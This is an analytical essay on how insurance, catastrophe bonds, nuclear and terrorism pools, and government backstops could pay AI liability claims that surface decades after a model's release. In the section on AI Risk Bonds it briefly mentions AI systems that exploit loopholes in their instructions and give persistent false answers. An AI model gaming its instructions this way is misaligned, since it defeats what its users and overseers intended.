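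Reti and Weil, however, calculate their multiple differently from the market. Artemis' *Elevated multiples and spreads persist in cat bond market* defines it as the coupon divided by the expected loss, and Bodoff and Gan (2021) give the same relationship as a formula. On that definition, the proposed bonds have a multiple of five to seven. Reti and Weil compare their own figure with a historical range of two to five from Artemis data, so their bonds would cost more, relative to that range, than the comparison suggests.

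Investors might want a higher multiple than Reti and Weil assume. The cyber bonds that the insurer Beazley issued in 2024 had an average multiple of 10.7, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. At that multiple, an AI bond with a 2 percent expected loss would need a coupon of about 21 percent, and $50 million a year would buy only $233 million of cover. Beazley's average had fallen to 6.8 by late 2025, within Reti and Weil's range. But cyber investors had models and claims data. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that bond markets would probably need loss data that is very hard to find for AI.

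Even $500 million is a modest sum for five of the world's largest AI developers. OpenAI alone reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. The calculation also assumes a single pool, so one developer's disaster could use up the collateral and leave the other four without cover until someone sold new bonds. Reti and Weil hope the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. They add that failure to sell the bonds at plausible prices would suggest that AI is riskier than developers or regulators assume. Such a failure might equally mean that investors couldn't understand the trigger.

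### When the disaster also hits investors' shares

Many investors buy catastrophe bonds because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. But Reti and Weil accept that an AI disaster severe enough to trigger a bond would probably also cut the value of AI companies' shares, so investors would lose on both at once. They suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares while collecting the bond's coupon.

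Hedging AI catastrophe bonds by betting against AI shares could be expensive. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of the bonds with a 12 percent coupon and bets against $50 million of AI shares. If a disaster wipes out the bonds and cuts the share prices by 60 percent, the bet earns $30 million, less than a third of what the fund loses on the bonds. If there is no disaster and the shares rise by 25 percent in a year, the bet loses $12.5 million, more than the $12 million coupon.

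Cyber bonds face the same objection. Pain cites an analysis that found past cyberattacks had little lasting effect on share prices, but warns that the record contains few very large losses. Diversification may also give little protection against heavy-tailed losses that occur together.

Correlation with the stock market would mainly affect the bond's price. The collateral is in safe assets, so a crash in AI shares would not reduce the money available to victims. Correlation is also less of a concern for a slow injury to one developer's users, which need not disturb the wider market. Such harm would be awkward to hedge, though, because the shares might fall when researchers published a study in 2038, years before a court award triggered the bond.

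### Letting developers write their own triggers

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) starts from present-day failures, such as persistent false answers and systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, instead of extreme disasters. Each developer would define the bad outcome that triggers a payout from its own bond. Accredited auditors would rate the trigger and the developer's risk management, and investors would set the price. Payouts would go directly from escrow to victims, which would be useful if a harm surfaced in 2045, when the developer might no longer exist to pass the money on.

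Their mathematical model has an investor choose between a safe asset and an AI bond. Each dollar grows to r in the safe asset. In the bond it grows to R, or to nothing if the trigger occurs. If the investor thinks the trigger has a probability p, the two are equally attractive when:

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Here *a* measures how much the investor dislikes risk. With a safe return of 4 percent and *a* equal to 2, the investor requires a return of about 12 percent to accept a 2 percent chance of losing everything, and about 21 percent to accept a 4 percent chance. If the chance of loss is above 12.5 percent, no return is high enough to sell the bond. The model assumes the investor puts everything into one asset, so a real fund, which would hold many bonds, would probably accept a lower return.

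The probability depends on the system's expected impact μ, the investor's uncertainty about it s, and the level of harm τ at which the bond pays:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

If μ is 4 units above τ, raising s from 1 to 1.25 raises p from 1.8 percent to 3.9 percent. A developer can therefore lower the coupon it pays by making its system safer or by disclosing more about it.

The developer can also make the bond cheaper by moving the trigger τ further away. The paper argues that investors would penalise triggers that are too narrow, but in its own model investors are safer with a trigger that almost never pays out. Victims would want a trigger that pays out more readily, but they have no part in setting the price. If the bonds were meant to compensate victims, a regulator would need to set a minimum standard for triggers.

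The model also rewards safety only if investors expect it to matter before the bond matures. If a developer removed a defect in 2027 that would have led to claims in 2045, the coupon on a three-year bond would hardly change.

### What happened to similar bonds

A few earlier bonds covered liability or a company's own operational failures.

| Bond | Size | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon Re, 2005: liability claims in the oil and gas industry | $405 million | Insurer's losses above $300 million over three years | Investors lost $12.69 million after several extensions |
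| Operational Re, 2016: Credit Suisse's losses from fraud, errors and system failures | 220 million Swiss francs | Losses above 3.5 billion francs in a year, from more than one event | No reported payout; three further bonds followed |
| Cal Phoenix Re, 2018: PG&E's wildfire liability | $200 million | Liability losses above $1.25 billion in a year | Investors expected to lose everything within a year |
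| Cyber bonds in the main market, 2023 to 2025 | $50 million to $300 million each | Mostly the insurer's own cyber losses | $1.235 billion outstanding at the end of 2025 |

The Avalon Re bonds are the closest match for liability that surfaces late. Their sponsor, Oil Casualty Insurance, insured energy companies against claims for injury and damage. The bonds were due to mature in June 2008, but the sponsor extended them repeatedly while it worked out the cost of the Buncefield oil depot explosion in England and a steam pipe explosion in New York. In 2009 it offered to buy back some of the middle-layer bonds for up to 85 cents on the dollar, according to Artemis' *Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. wants to buy back Avalon Re notes*.

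The losses eventually came to $314.1 million. The bonds covered 90 percent of the amount above $300 million, so the lowest layer paid $12.69 million. Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd* reports that people later cited the deal as a badly designed bond because its outcome took years to emerge. Everyone at least knew when the explosions had happened, so an injury that nobody had noticed would be far harder to settle.

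PG&E's bond worked much faster. The Camp fire broke out three months after the sale, and by May 2019 state investigators had blamed PG&E's power lines. Artemis' *Cal Phoenix Re Ltd. (Series 2018-1)* then forecast a full payout. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy by then, but the investors' money was held in a trust, so the payout didn't depend on the company's finances. This is the best precedent for an AI bond that covers a sudden disaster.

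The protection was expensive, however. The coupon was 7.5 percent, but intermediaries' fees helped bring the total to almost $27 million a year, about 13.4 percent of the cover, according to Artemis' *PG&E’s wildfire cat bond cost it almost $27m per-year in premium*. If similar costs added six percentage points to Reti and Weil's coupon, their $50 million would buy only $250 million to $313 million of cover.

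Credit Suisse found it harder to attract investors. It first sought 630 million francs but sold 220 million. According to Artemis' *Operational Re Ltd*, the riskier notes paid 5.5 percent, about 37 times the modelled expected loss of 0.15 percent. Such multiples are often high when the expected loss is tiny, but this one suggests that investors put little trust in the model.

The bank later lost billions when the investment firm Archegos collapsed, and its catastrophe bonds fell in value but did not pay out. Its rival UBS took it over in 2023. Artemis' *Operational Re IV cat bonds redeemed following UBS acquisition of Credit Suisse* reports that the underlying insurance policy did not transfer to UBS and that investors got their money back early. An analyst at the rating agency DBRS Morningstar had assumed that the cover would transfer, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Insurance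 Journal. An AI developer bought by a competitor could lose its cover in the same way.

Cyber bonds show that investors can get used to a new risk, since prices have fallen and the amount outstanding grew by 57 percent in 2025. But the growth came from a few existing sponsors. Artemis reported that S&P counted no new sponsors that year and thought AXIS and Swiss Re were unlikely to renew. Most of these bonds cover single large incidents and last two to three years. Pain found that many investors want rare, extreme risks and dislike having collateral tied up while claims develop.

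### Which bond would pay in 2045

One $10 million award would not trigger any of these bonds, which start to pay only after hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. Suppose instead that 100 users suffer the same injury between 2032 and 2041, and that in spring 2045 courts award each of them $10 million. By then the developer has sold six three-year bonds, one every third July since 2027. Each covers up to $500 million of losses above the first $500 million.

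| Trigger | Bond that might apply | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Court awards for harm during the bond's term | Those sold in 2030, 2033, 2036 and 2039 | Nothing, because all four have repaid their investors |
| Court awards made during the term | The one sold in 2042 | $500 million, unless it excludes the 2027 model |
| Measured event | None | Nothing, because the injuries developed without a measurable event |
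| Industry-wide losses during the term | The one sold in 2042 | Up to $500 million, if the industry's total is high enough |

Extending the four earlier bonds would not have helped. If the harm was spread evenly over the ten years, at most $300 million of it fell within any one bond's term, so none would have reached the $500 million threshold. The developer would also have needed a reason to extend them, and nobody suspected a loss in 2036, so the bond sold in 2033 would have matured as planned. Reti and Weil's combination of two triggers would also have failed, because no money would have moved into escrow without a measured failure.

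The bond sold in 2042 has the same weakness as claims-made insurance. If researchers had published evidence of harm in 2038, investors would probably have refused to cover the 2027 model or charged a great deal for it. Artemis' *Operational Re IV Ltd., $217.25m op-risk cat bond issued* reports that, after the bank's scandals, Credit Suisse's last bond may have excluded past events. If investors accepted the old model but saw a 20 percent chance each year of losing everything, and wanted a coupon of five times the expected loss, the coupon would be 100 percent and a year's cover would cost as much as it could pay out.

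The developer must also still exist in 2042 to sell the bond, and in 2045 to pay the first $500 million of awards. If it failed after selling the bond, victims would receive at most half of what courts had awarded them, and only if the contract kept the cover in force and required the payout to go to them.

A single 18-year bond would avoid the need to renew. But many catastrophe bond funds let investors withdraw money regularly, and European funds of the most common regulated type must allow withdrawals at least twice a month. These funds could not easily hold a bond they might be unable to sell for most of two decades. A pension fund could wait longer, but it would have to set a price in 2027 for a harm that researchers might first describe in 2038.

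Keeping cover in place is expensive even if the price never changes. At a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, 18 years of payments on $1 billion of cover total $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion, before fees and without discounting. A ring-fenced trust earning 5 percent a year would provide the same $1 billion in 2045 for a refundable deposit of $416 million. Discounted at the same 5 percent, the bond payments cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, roughly three to four times the deposit.

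The bonds' one advantage over the trust is that the full $1 billion is available from the first day. In 2028, the trust would hold less than half of that. A developer could use both, with bonds covering the gap while the trust grows. In the first year the gap would be $584 million, and covering it would cost about $58 million to $82 million. The gap would shrink to about $355 million by 2036, and by 2045 the developer would need no bonds, provided that its estimate of $1 billion was right.

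## Nuclear and terrorism pools as models for a government backstop

A catastrophe bond expires after a few years and an insurer can leave the market, but the American and British governments will almost certainly still exist in 2045. A government can also force companies to buy cover or to pay for one another's accidents. The United States began backing insurance for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, and Britain did the same for terrorism in 1993. CSIS points out that each time, private insurers had refused to carry the worst losses alone.

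Lawmakers designed these programmes for sudden disasters, but nuclear accidents can also cause cancers that appear decades later. The way insurers have handled claims for those cancers is the best guide to how they would handle claims for AI harms that surface decades after deployment.

### Who pays after an American nuclear accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 spreads the cost of a reactor accident across the American nuclear industry. Each site must first have $500 million of liability insurance, up from $450 million before January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*. American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies, is the only pool that sells it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22 percent of the cover. The catastrophe bonds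 that Reti and Weil propose for AI would cost 10 to 14 percent.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of every commercial power reactor in the country must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, however well they run their own plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors. If a court finds that claims may exceed the $500 million and the owners' contributions combined, it can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent.

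| Layer | Amount | When the industry pays |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own insurance | $500 million | Premiums every year |
| Charge on 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | After the accident, in annual instalments |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | $0.75 billion | After the accident, if claims may exceed the first two layers |
| Total | $16.3 billion | |

The total is also the cap on liability. If damages exceed it, Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more help. The Act does not commit the government to pay any particular sum, although Trout and colleagues describe the top layer as the government's.

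The Price-Anderson Act puts the cost of a nuclear accident on the plant's operator, whose cover also pays for other companies that might be at fault, such as the reactor's designer or the supplier of a faulty valve. After a serious accident, the operator must also give up most of its usual defences, so claimants don't have to prove negligence. One federal court hears all the claims. If they may exceed the cap on liability, the court has to set aside part of the money for injuries that nobody has discovered yet, a protection that later claimants on the Manville asbestos trust didn't have.

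The second layer costs reactor owners nothing until there is an accident, so it works only if they still exist and can pay when one happens. A reactor runs for decades under a federal licence, and its owner can't easily abandon it. Even so, collecting the full charge would have taken almost ten years in 2004, when, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation*, each plant owed at most $10 million a year and $95.8 million in total. GAO examined plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies are not normally responsible for their debts.

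An AI pool on this model would depend on far fewer companies. When a reactor closes, the American nuclear pool shrinks by about $166 million, or 1 percent. If five AI developers each promised $4 billion in 2027, the pool would be worth $20 billion, but it would shrink to $8 billion if three of them were gone by 2045.

### The dispute over the cap

Reactor owners wouldn't pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause, because their liability is capped at $16.3 billion. Critics call this an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Supporters reply that the Price-Anderson Act guarantees victims a source of compensation that an ordinary lawsuit might provide much later or not at all.

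The American Nuclear Society says the Act has cost taxpayers very little, and Trout and colleagues note that it has earned the government a modest profit. These results do not refute the critics, because a subsidy for a rare disaster has no visible cost until the disaster happens.

In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation and lowered the estimate to about $2.3 million.

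Estimates vary this much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has hardly ever happened. If the worst accident would cost $116.3 billion, the cap would spare the industry $100 billion. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth $1 million a year for that reactor. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it is worth $10 million a year.

Such calculations also assume that somebody would pay the full $116.3 billion if there were no cap. An owner worth $5 billion would pay about $5 billion and go bankrupt, while the Act gives victims of the same accident $16.3 billion. An AI cap could be defended in the same way, provided it was well above what any one developer could pay and the money was actually available.

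### Claims made 10 to 30 years after an accident

Europe's nuclear rules are more relevant to a claim made in 2045. The Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that covers Britain and much of western Europe, originally ended the right to compensation ten years after an accident unless a country chose a longer period. Many radiation-induced cancers take longer than that to appear. A revision signed in 2004, which took effect in January 2022, gives people 30 years to claim for death or personal injury and keeps the ten-year limit for property damage.

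Insurers would cover injury claims from the first ten years but were generally unwilling to cover the next twenty. Their reluctance is understandable. Suppose an accident exposes 100,000 people, of whom about 40,000 would have developed cancer anyway, and radiation causes another 1,000 cases. Doctors usually can't determine which 1,000 those are. An insurer would have to hold money for up to 30 years against claims from any of the 41,000, without knowing how courts would decide which cancers the radiation caused.

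The revised treaty makes the state responsible, up to the treaty's minimum liability, when an operator's insurance is unavailable or insufficient. Governments, including Britain's, therefore took on the later claims that insurers had declined to cover.

American law sets no fixed deadline for claims after a serious nuclear accident. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause. But their claims can still fail for lack of proof. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and federal courts threw out their claims because the evidence did not show they had received a large enough dose of radiation.

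A late AI claim would be harder to insure than a nuclear one in nearly every respect. After a reactor accident, insurers know the date and place, and scientists can estimate people's exposure. Even with that information, nuclear insurers wanted to cover claims for only ten years. The 2045 claim would come too late, whether the ten years ran from the model's release or from the injury.

### Terrorism insurance in the United States

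Hemenway (2026) reports in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that standard commercial policies covered terrorism before September 2001, either explicitly or because they didn't mention it. Most AI cover today likewise exists because policies don't mention AI. After the 9/11 attacks, insurers excluded terrorism. According to Trout and colleagues, borrowers could no longer meet their banks' insurance requirements, which grounded commercial flights and stopped major building projects.

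Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under the current rules, the government shares an insurer's losses in these steps:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies that an event was an act of terrorism.
2. The insurance industry's losses from certified acts pass $200 million in a calendar year.
3. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the types of insurance in the programme.
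4. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above that, until the combined losses for the year reach $100 billion.
5. If insurers' own share of the losses is below a set total for the industry, the Treasury later recovers the difference, plus 40 percent, through a surcharge on commercial policies.

An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $1 billion of losses bears the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, for a total of $360 million. The government pays the other $640 million.

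Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise. Trout and colleagues call the programme "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An insurance trade association says it has cost taxpayers almost nothing. Both can be right, because the Treasury has never certified an attack and the programme has never paid a claim.

The programme expires at the end of 2027 unless Congress renews it. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29 to extend it through 2034 (Hemenway, 2026, *US House Passes Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Backstop Through 2034*). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The two bills differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*), and Congress had not reconciled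 them by early December.

The deadline already affects insurers and their customers, who are negotiating policies that run past 2027. An AI programme with the same seven-year extensions would need renewing in 2034 and again in 2041 to cover a claim in 2045. Price-Anderson would be a safer model in this respect because Congress has extended it to 2065.

### How Pool Re charges for its cover

Britain's terrorism pool began after the Provisional IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in 1992 and Bishopsgate in 1993. Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and insurers could not keep covering commercial buildings in London without reinsurance. With the government's support, the industry set up Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by the insurers it serves.

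Pool Re's members bear the first part of any loss and pay premiums for reinsurance above that. Pool Re pays claims from a fund and pays the Treasury for a guarantee in case the fund runs out. The industry pays for the backstop before an attack, whereas in the United States any charge comes afterwards.

In 2018 Pool Re began to cover physical damage from cyber terrorism. CSIS treats this as a precedent for adapting a government backstop to digital risks. The precedent doesn't apply to the running example, though, because Pool Re covers damage to commercial property and the resulting loss of income, not a company's liability for injuring someone.

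Its system of advance payment would suit late claims much better than charging the surviving developers. Suppose five AI developers each paid $100 million into a pool at the end of every year from 2027 to 2036, and the pool earned 5 percent a year. It would hold about $9.8 billion at the end of 2045 if it had paid no claims by then, even if all five developers had closed in 2037. The pool would resemble the ring-fenced trust, except that any developer's victims could draw on all five developers' money. A careful developer might object that its payments would compensate people whom a careless rival had injured.

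### When the loss has no clear date

Both terrorism programmes would need new rules to handle an injury that develops slowly, because both are triggered by an attack at a particular time. In the running example, an official could date the event to the model's release in 2027, the first injury in 2032 or the court award in 2045.

The choice of date would decide who paid. In the catastrophe bond example, 100 users win $10 million each in 2045 for injuries spread evenly over 2032 to 2041. If the American rules dated the losses by injury, each of those ten years would have $100 million in losses, below the $200 million threshold. If the rules dated them by award, the full $1 billion would fall in 2045 and the programme could start to pay.

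The deductible would also depend on the date assigned to a loss, so an insurer could gain by leaving the business. An insurer that sold $1 billion of relevant cover in 2031 and had left by 2044 would bear the first $200 million of losses dated to 2032, but would have no deductible for losses dated to 2045.

CSIS wants any AI law to define three things in advance: the kind of model failure that counts, the total loss at which the programme starts to pay, and the official who certifies it. It cites the pharmaceutical company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The case did not settle until January 2024, even though nobody disputed when the attack had happened, so an argument about a slow injury could last longer.

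A legislature could avoid some of this by having officials certify that a model is defective instead of certifying an event. All injuries from the same defect would then count as one loss, dated to the model's release. Insurers and developers would need to know the rule before 2027. If Congress adopted it in 2044, it would add liability under policies already sold, as Superfund did for the insurers of old waste dumps.

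### Making the developer alone liable

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear rules to frontier AI. A developer would be liable for a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the threat involved, or whether they affected critical infrastructure.

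Under Trout's regime, the developer would be strictly and exclusively liable, so it would pay even if it had been careful, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. Trout argues that developers can usually prevent such losses more cheaply than anyone else, and that having a single liable party reduces litigation and leaves insurers with more capacity to offer.

Liability would also have a cap, well above what developers could pay on their own. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make anyone more careful. Developers would instead do less, and the public would lose some of the benefits of AI.

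Developers would have to buy insurance for this liability, partly because they can't pay for a catastrophe themselves. The developers that most underestimate the danger may also be the ones that race ahead and succeed, and a premium makes even an overconfident company pay now for a distant and uncertain loss. Compulsory cover also stops the safest developers from opting out and leaving insurers with the riskiest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for governments to require liability insurance on the nuclear model, according to CSIS.

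Exclusive liability could hurt people who claim late. If the developer has closed by 2045, a claimant's best option may be to sue a hospital or school that deployed the model, but the law would forbid it. The claimant would depend entirely on the developer's old insurance. Trout does not specify whether the compulsory policies should be occurrence or claims-made. A law that made liability exclusive would need to require occurrence cover, which can pay claims made after the developer has closed.

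### A government indemnity priced by survey

Some losses would be too large even for compulsory insurance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government promise to cover these losses and that it charge developers a fee that reflects the risk. The fee would apply to each training run above a threshold of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms. Trout notes that the old federal fees for nuclear indemnity depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

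A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate how likely they are. The experts would include the developers, which know things about their models that outsiders don't but have an obvious reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore pay people for their answers using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. The main part of the score for an answer is:

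score = ln(share who gave the answer / share the group predicted)

Suppose 30 percent of the experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, and the group had predicted that 15 percent would. Each expert who gave that answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If only 7.5 percent had given it, each would score about −0.69. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to be honest and have no other reason to lie. To remove the developers' main reason to lie, the agency could ignore a developer's own estimates when setting that developer's fee. It would also need heavy fines for collusion.

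Trout recommends spending the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. Under a formula called quadratic financing, developers would contribute to the projects they found useful, and the government would top up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing to $4 million from a single developer.

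This plan has two advantages for a late claimant. The government collects the fee when the developer trains the model and still has money, and the government is likely to still exist in 2045. The survey can also cover harm over any period, including the next 18 years. At 5 percent interest, a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion loss in 2045 would require a fee of about $4.2 million in 2027.

However, the experts can only price the disasters on the list, which may leave out an injury that nobody has recognised yet. If the fees have been spent on research, future taxpayers will also have to pay the claims. The research may still be a good use of the money if it prevents the injuries. Trout accepts that the government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

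### Making developers pay for one another

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposes three tiers of coverage. Developers of frontier models would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for extreme losses. The plan borrows from crop, flood and malpractice insurance and from the nuclear and terrorism programmes. The industry pool is unusual among these proposals because it is meant for ordinary losses, so a single $10 million award might qualify.

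*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer fails after causing a catastrophe, the other developers would pay whatever damages it could not. The plan is based on the state guaranty funds that pay policyholders when an American insurer becomes insolvent. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, using a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

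If a developer failed in 2045 with $100 million in assets and owed $1 billion to 100 injured users, the surviving developers would pay the remaining $900 million between them.

Developers might take more risks if their rivals pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is that rivals would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own assets. Friedman also argues that victims already bear any losses a developer can't pay for. Under the plan, rivals would bear those losses instead, and unlike victims, they could inspect one another and insist on common safety rules.

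This argument works for a disaster in 2028, when the companies that pay could have monitored the one that failed. It is weaker for a claim in 2045, because a developer founded in 2040 could not have influenced a model from 2027. That developer would be in a similar position to the new British insurers that pay the mesothelioma levy. Lawmakers could instead charge the companies that were active in 2027, but some of those might also have closed.

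In July 2026, Trout and colleagues suggested that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear companies have done with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An AI mutual would hold its members' money, pay for safety research and set standards, while ordinary insurers and reinsurers would supply expertise and a smaller share of the capital. The government could backstop the mutual in return for premiums, security requirements and transparency. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models, which no private company could carry out.

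According to CSIS, the report sketches about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The $500 million matches the insurance at a nuclear site. The proportions in the report's diagram of cover for an AI catastrophe are labeled as illustrative, so the numbers are a starting point for discussion rather than an estimate of what AI could cost, which nobody yet has the loss data to make.

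None of the proposals is primarily about late claims. If the developer has closed and 100 users win $1 billion in 2045, they might work as follows:

| Proposal | Who might pay | Why claimants might go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance with exclusive liability | The developer's old insurers | The policies were claims-made, and claimants can't sue deployers |
| Indemnity priced by survey | The government | The injury was not on the list of disasters |
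| Three tiers | Old insurers, then the industry pool | The pool may not cover members that have closed |
| Shared residual liability | The surviving developers | The loss may be too small to count as a catastrophe |
| Mutual above a $500 million retention | The mutual, up to $500 million | Nobody may be left to pay the first $500 million |

The federal layer of a Price-Anderson system for AI would never pay in this case, because a $1 billion loss is far below the tens of billions in the industry pool. A backstop for enormous losses doesn't help people whose losses are moderate but surface late.

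### Few reactors, many users

CSIS supports a layered backstop for AI but sees a limit to the nuclear comparison. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident at one is a single local event. Businesses have built AI models into millions of processes, so one defect could injure people or damage companies in thousands of places with no common regulator.

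The best reply is that a pool can work without a count of potential victims, as long as the companies paying into it can be counted. A reactor accident could also injure thousands of people, and the Act routes their claims to one operator. Trout would do the same for AI by making the developer exclusively liable, and Trout and colleagues note that there are inherently few frontier developers to insure. CSIS partly concedes this point by saying that much of the risk is concentrated in the models themselves.

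That reply is convincing on who should pay, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that a disaster had happened. A reactor meltdown is obvious, but if a model harms one user in 10,000, each clinic or school may see a single case and treat it as bad luck. A pool for AI would need someone to collect reports from all these institutions. The voluntary incident database that CSIS recommends would help with failures that businesses notice, but detecting slow injuries would probably also require long-term studies of users.

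CSIS wants Congress to prepare the backstop now and introduce it in stages, once there is enough data to set its limits. It argues that if AI proves insurable, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. This is too optimistic, because a free guarantee can encourage risk-taking even if it is never used. Waiting is also a problem for late claims, because by the time there is enough data on slow losses, the developer of the 2027 model may have stopped paying into any scheme.

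### Dividing losses by time

The AI proposals mostly divide losses by size, with private insurers paying the first part and the industry or the government paying the rest. The gap in European nuclear cover suggests dividing them by time as well. Insurers could cover claims made in the first ten years after a model's release, and the government could cover those made in the following twenty. For the 2027 model, insurers would cover claims made until 2037 and the government those made from then until 2057, so the government would pay the 2045 claim.

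A release date is much easier to establish than the date of a slow injury, although lawmakers would need a rule for major updates. Insurers would know when their obligations ended, which might persuade some to sell cover that they now refuse. They would have to pay any claim filed before the deadline, because otherwise they could profit by stalling.

A government is well placed to cover the later years because it doesn't have to set capital aside in advance. In the earlier example of 100 policies on one model, an insurer would have needed an extra $11.6 billion to compensate investors for 30 years, though the expected loss was $100 million. A government can borrow or raise taxes when the claims arrive, so it could charge much closer to $100 million for the same cover.

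Taxpayers would then carry the risk that the estimate was wrong. If the true chance of a defect was 5 percent instead of 1 percent, developers would have received a subsidy of $400 million. To allow for this, the government could initially set the charge on each model above the best estimate and give a refund if no harm appeared. It would need to collect the charge at release, when the developer can still pay.

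## Which arrangements keep developers careful

A charge at release builds up money for late claimants, but it makes a developer more careful only if the charge is lower for a safer model. The same is true of insurance premiums and bond coupons. An arrangement could therefore pay every claimant in full in 2045 without having given the developer any reason in 2027 to prevent the injuries.

### Why a company that can't pay takes less care

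In the standard theory, developed by the economist Steven Shavell, a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take any safety measure that costs less than the damages it can expect to avoid. A judgment-proof company has a weaker reason, because it can't lose more than it owns.

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $3 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But a developer with $200 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard would reduce its expected losses by only $1 million, and it would not buy it. Insurance can correct this incentive or make it worse, depending on how the insurer sets the price.

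| Developer | Saving from the safeguard | Worth $3 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Able to pay $1 billion, uninsured | $5 million | Yes |
| Worth $200 million, uninsured | $1 million | No |
| Fully insured, at a price that follows the risk | $5 million | Yes |
| Fully insured, at the same price either way | Nothing | No |

The last row is a case of moral hazard, because the developer has even less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

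A developer worth $200 million wouldn't choose to buy full cover, because the premium would be at least $10 million and its own expected loss without insurance is only $2 million. Economists therefore usually pair this theory with a law requiring insurance. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental hazards, including oil drilling, that companies with few assets take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

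Money that a company spends on safety is money its victims can't collect if it goes bankrupt, so the victims in effect pay part of the cost. In theory, this might lead a poor company to spend too much on preventing accidents. But the effect hardly matters for rare disasters. In the example, the developer would have lost the $3 million anyway in at most 1 percent of cases.

According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only if the company was taking too little care before it was insured and the insurer's efforts to correct this outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates. Insurers try harder when they have a few large customers than when they have many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

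### Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof

Trout asked whether each leading developer could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, about the most that private insurers could cover for one company. On 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups could not. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Anthropic's position has since improved. It has $131 billion in cash, so it could pay $20 billion and keep about 85 percent.

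The article concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. Trout had not expected this result and had described "an extreme judgment-proof problem" in an earlier paper. Friedman, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2025), still lists that problem as one of three main causes of underinvestment in safety, along with the race between developers and the slow pace of regulation.

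Trout thinks four other pressures matter more. The race for customers rewards new capabilities over protection against rare disasters. A developer's safety research also helps competitors that paid nothing for it. One company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry, yet each company would rather leave the expense of prevention to others. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident. Liability can't solve all of this. Weil, who wants liability at the centre of AI governance, accepts in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that it is a poor way to get shared safety research done.

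To support this ranking, Trout asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and doubts that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, would behave much differently. This is an intuition about two people, and it applies to a disaster that strikes while their companies are rich. On long-tail liability, Trout calls the judgment-proof problem "especially acute but difficult for insurers to remedy". These views are compatible because a developer that could easily pay $20 billion in 2027 may have nothing left in 2045.

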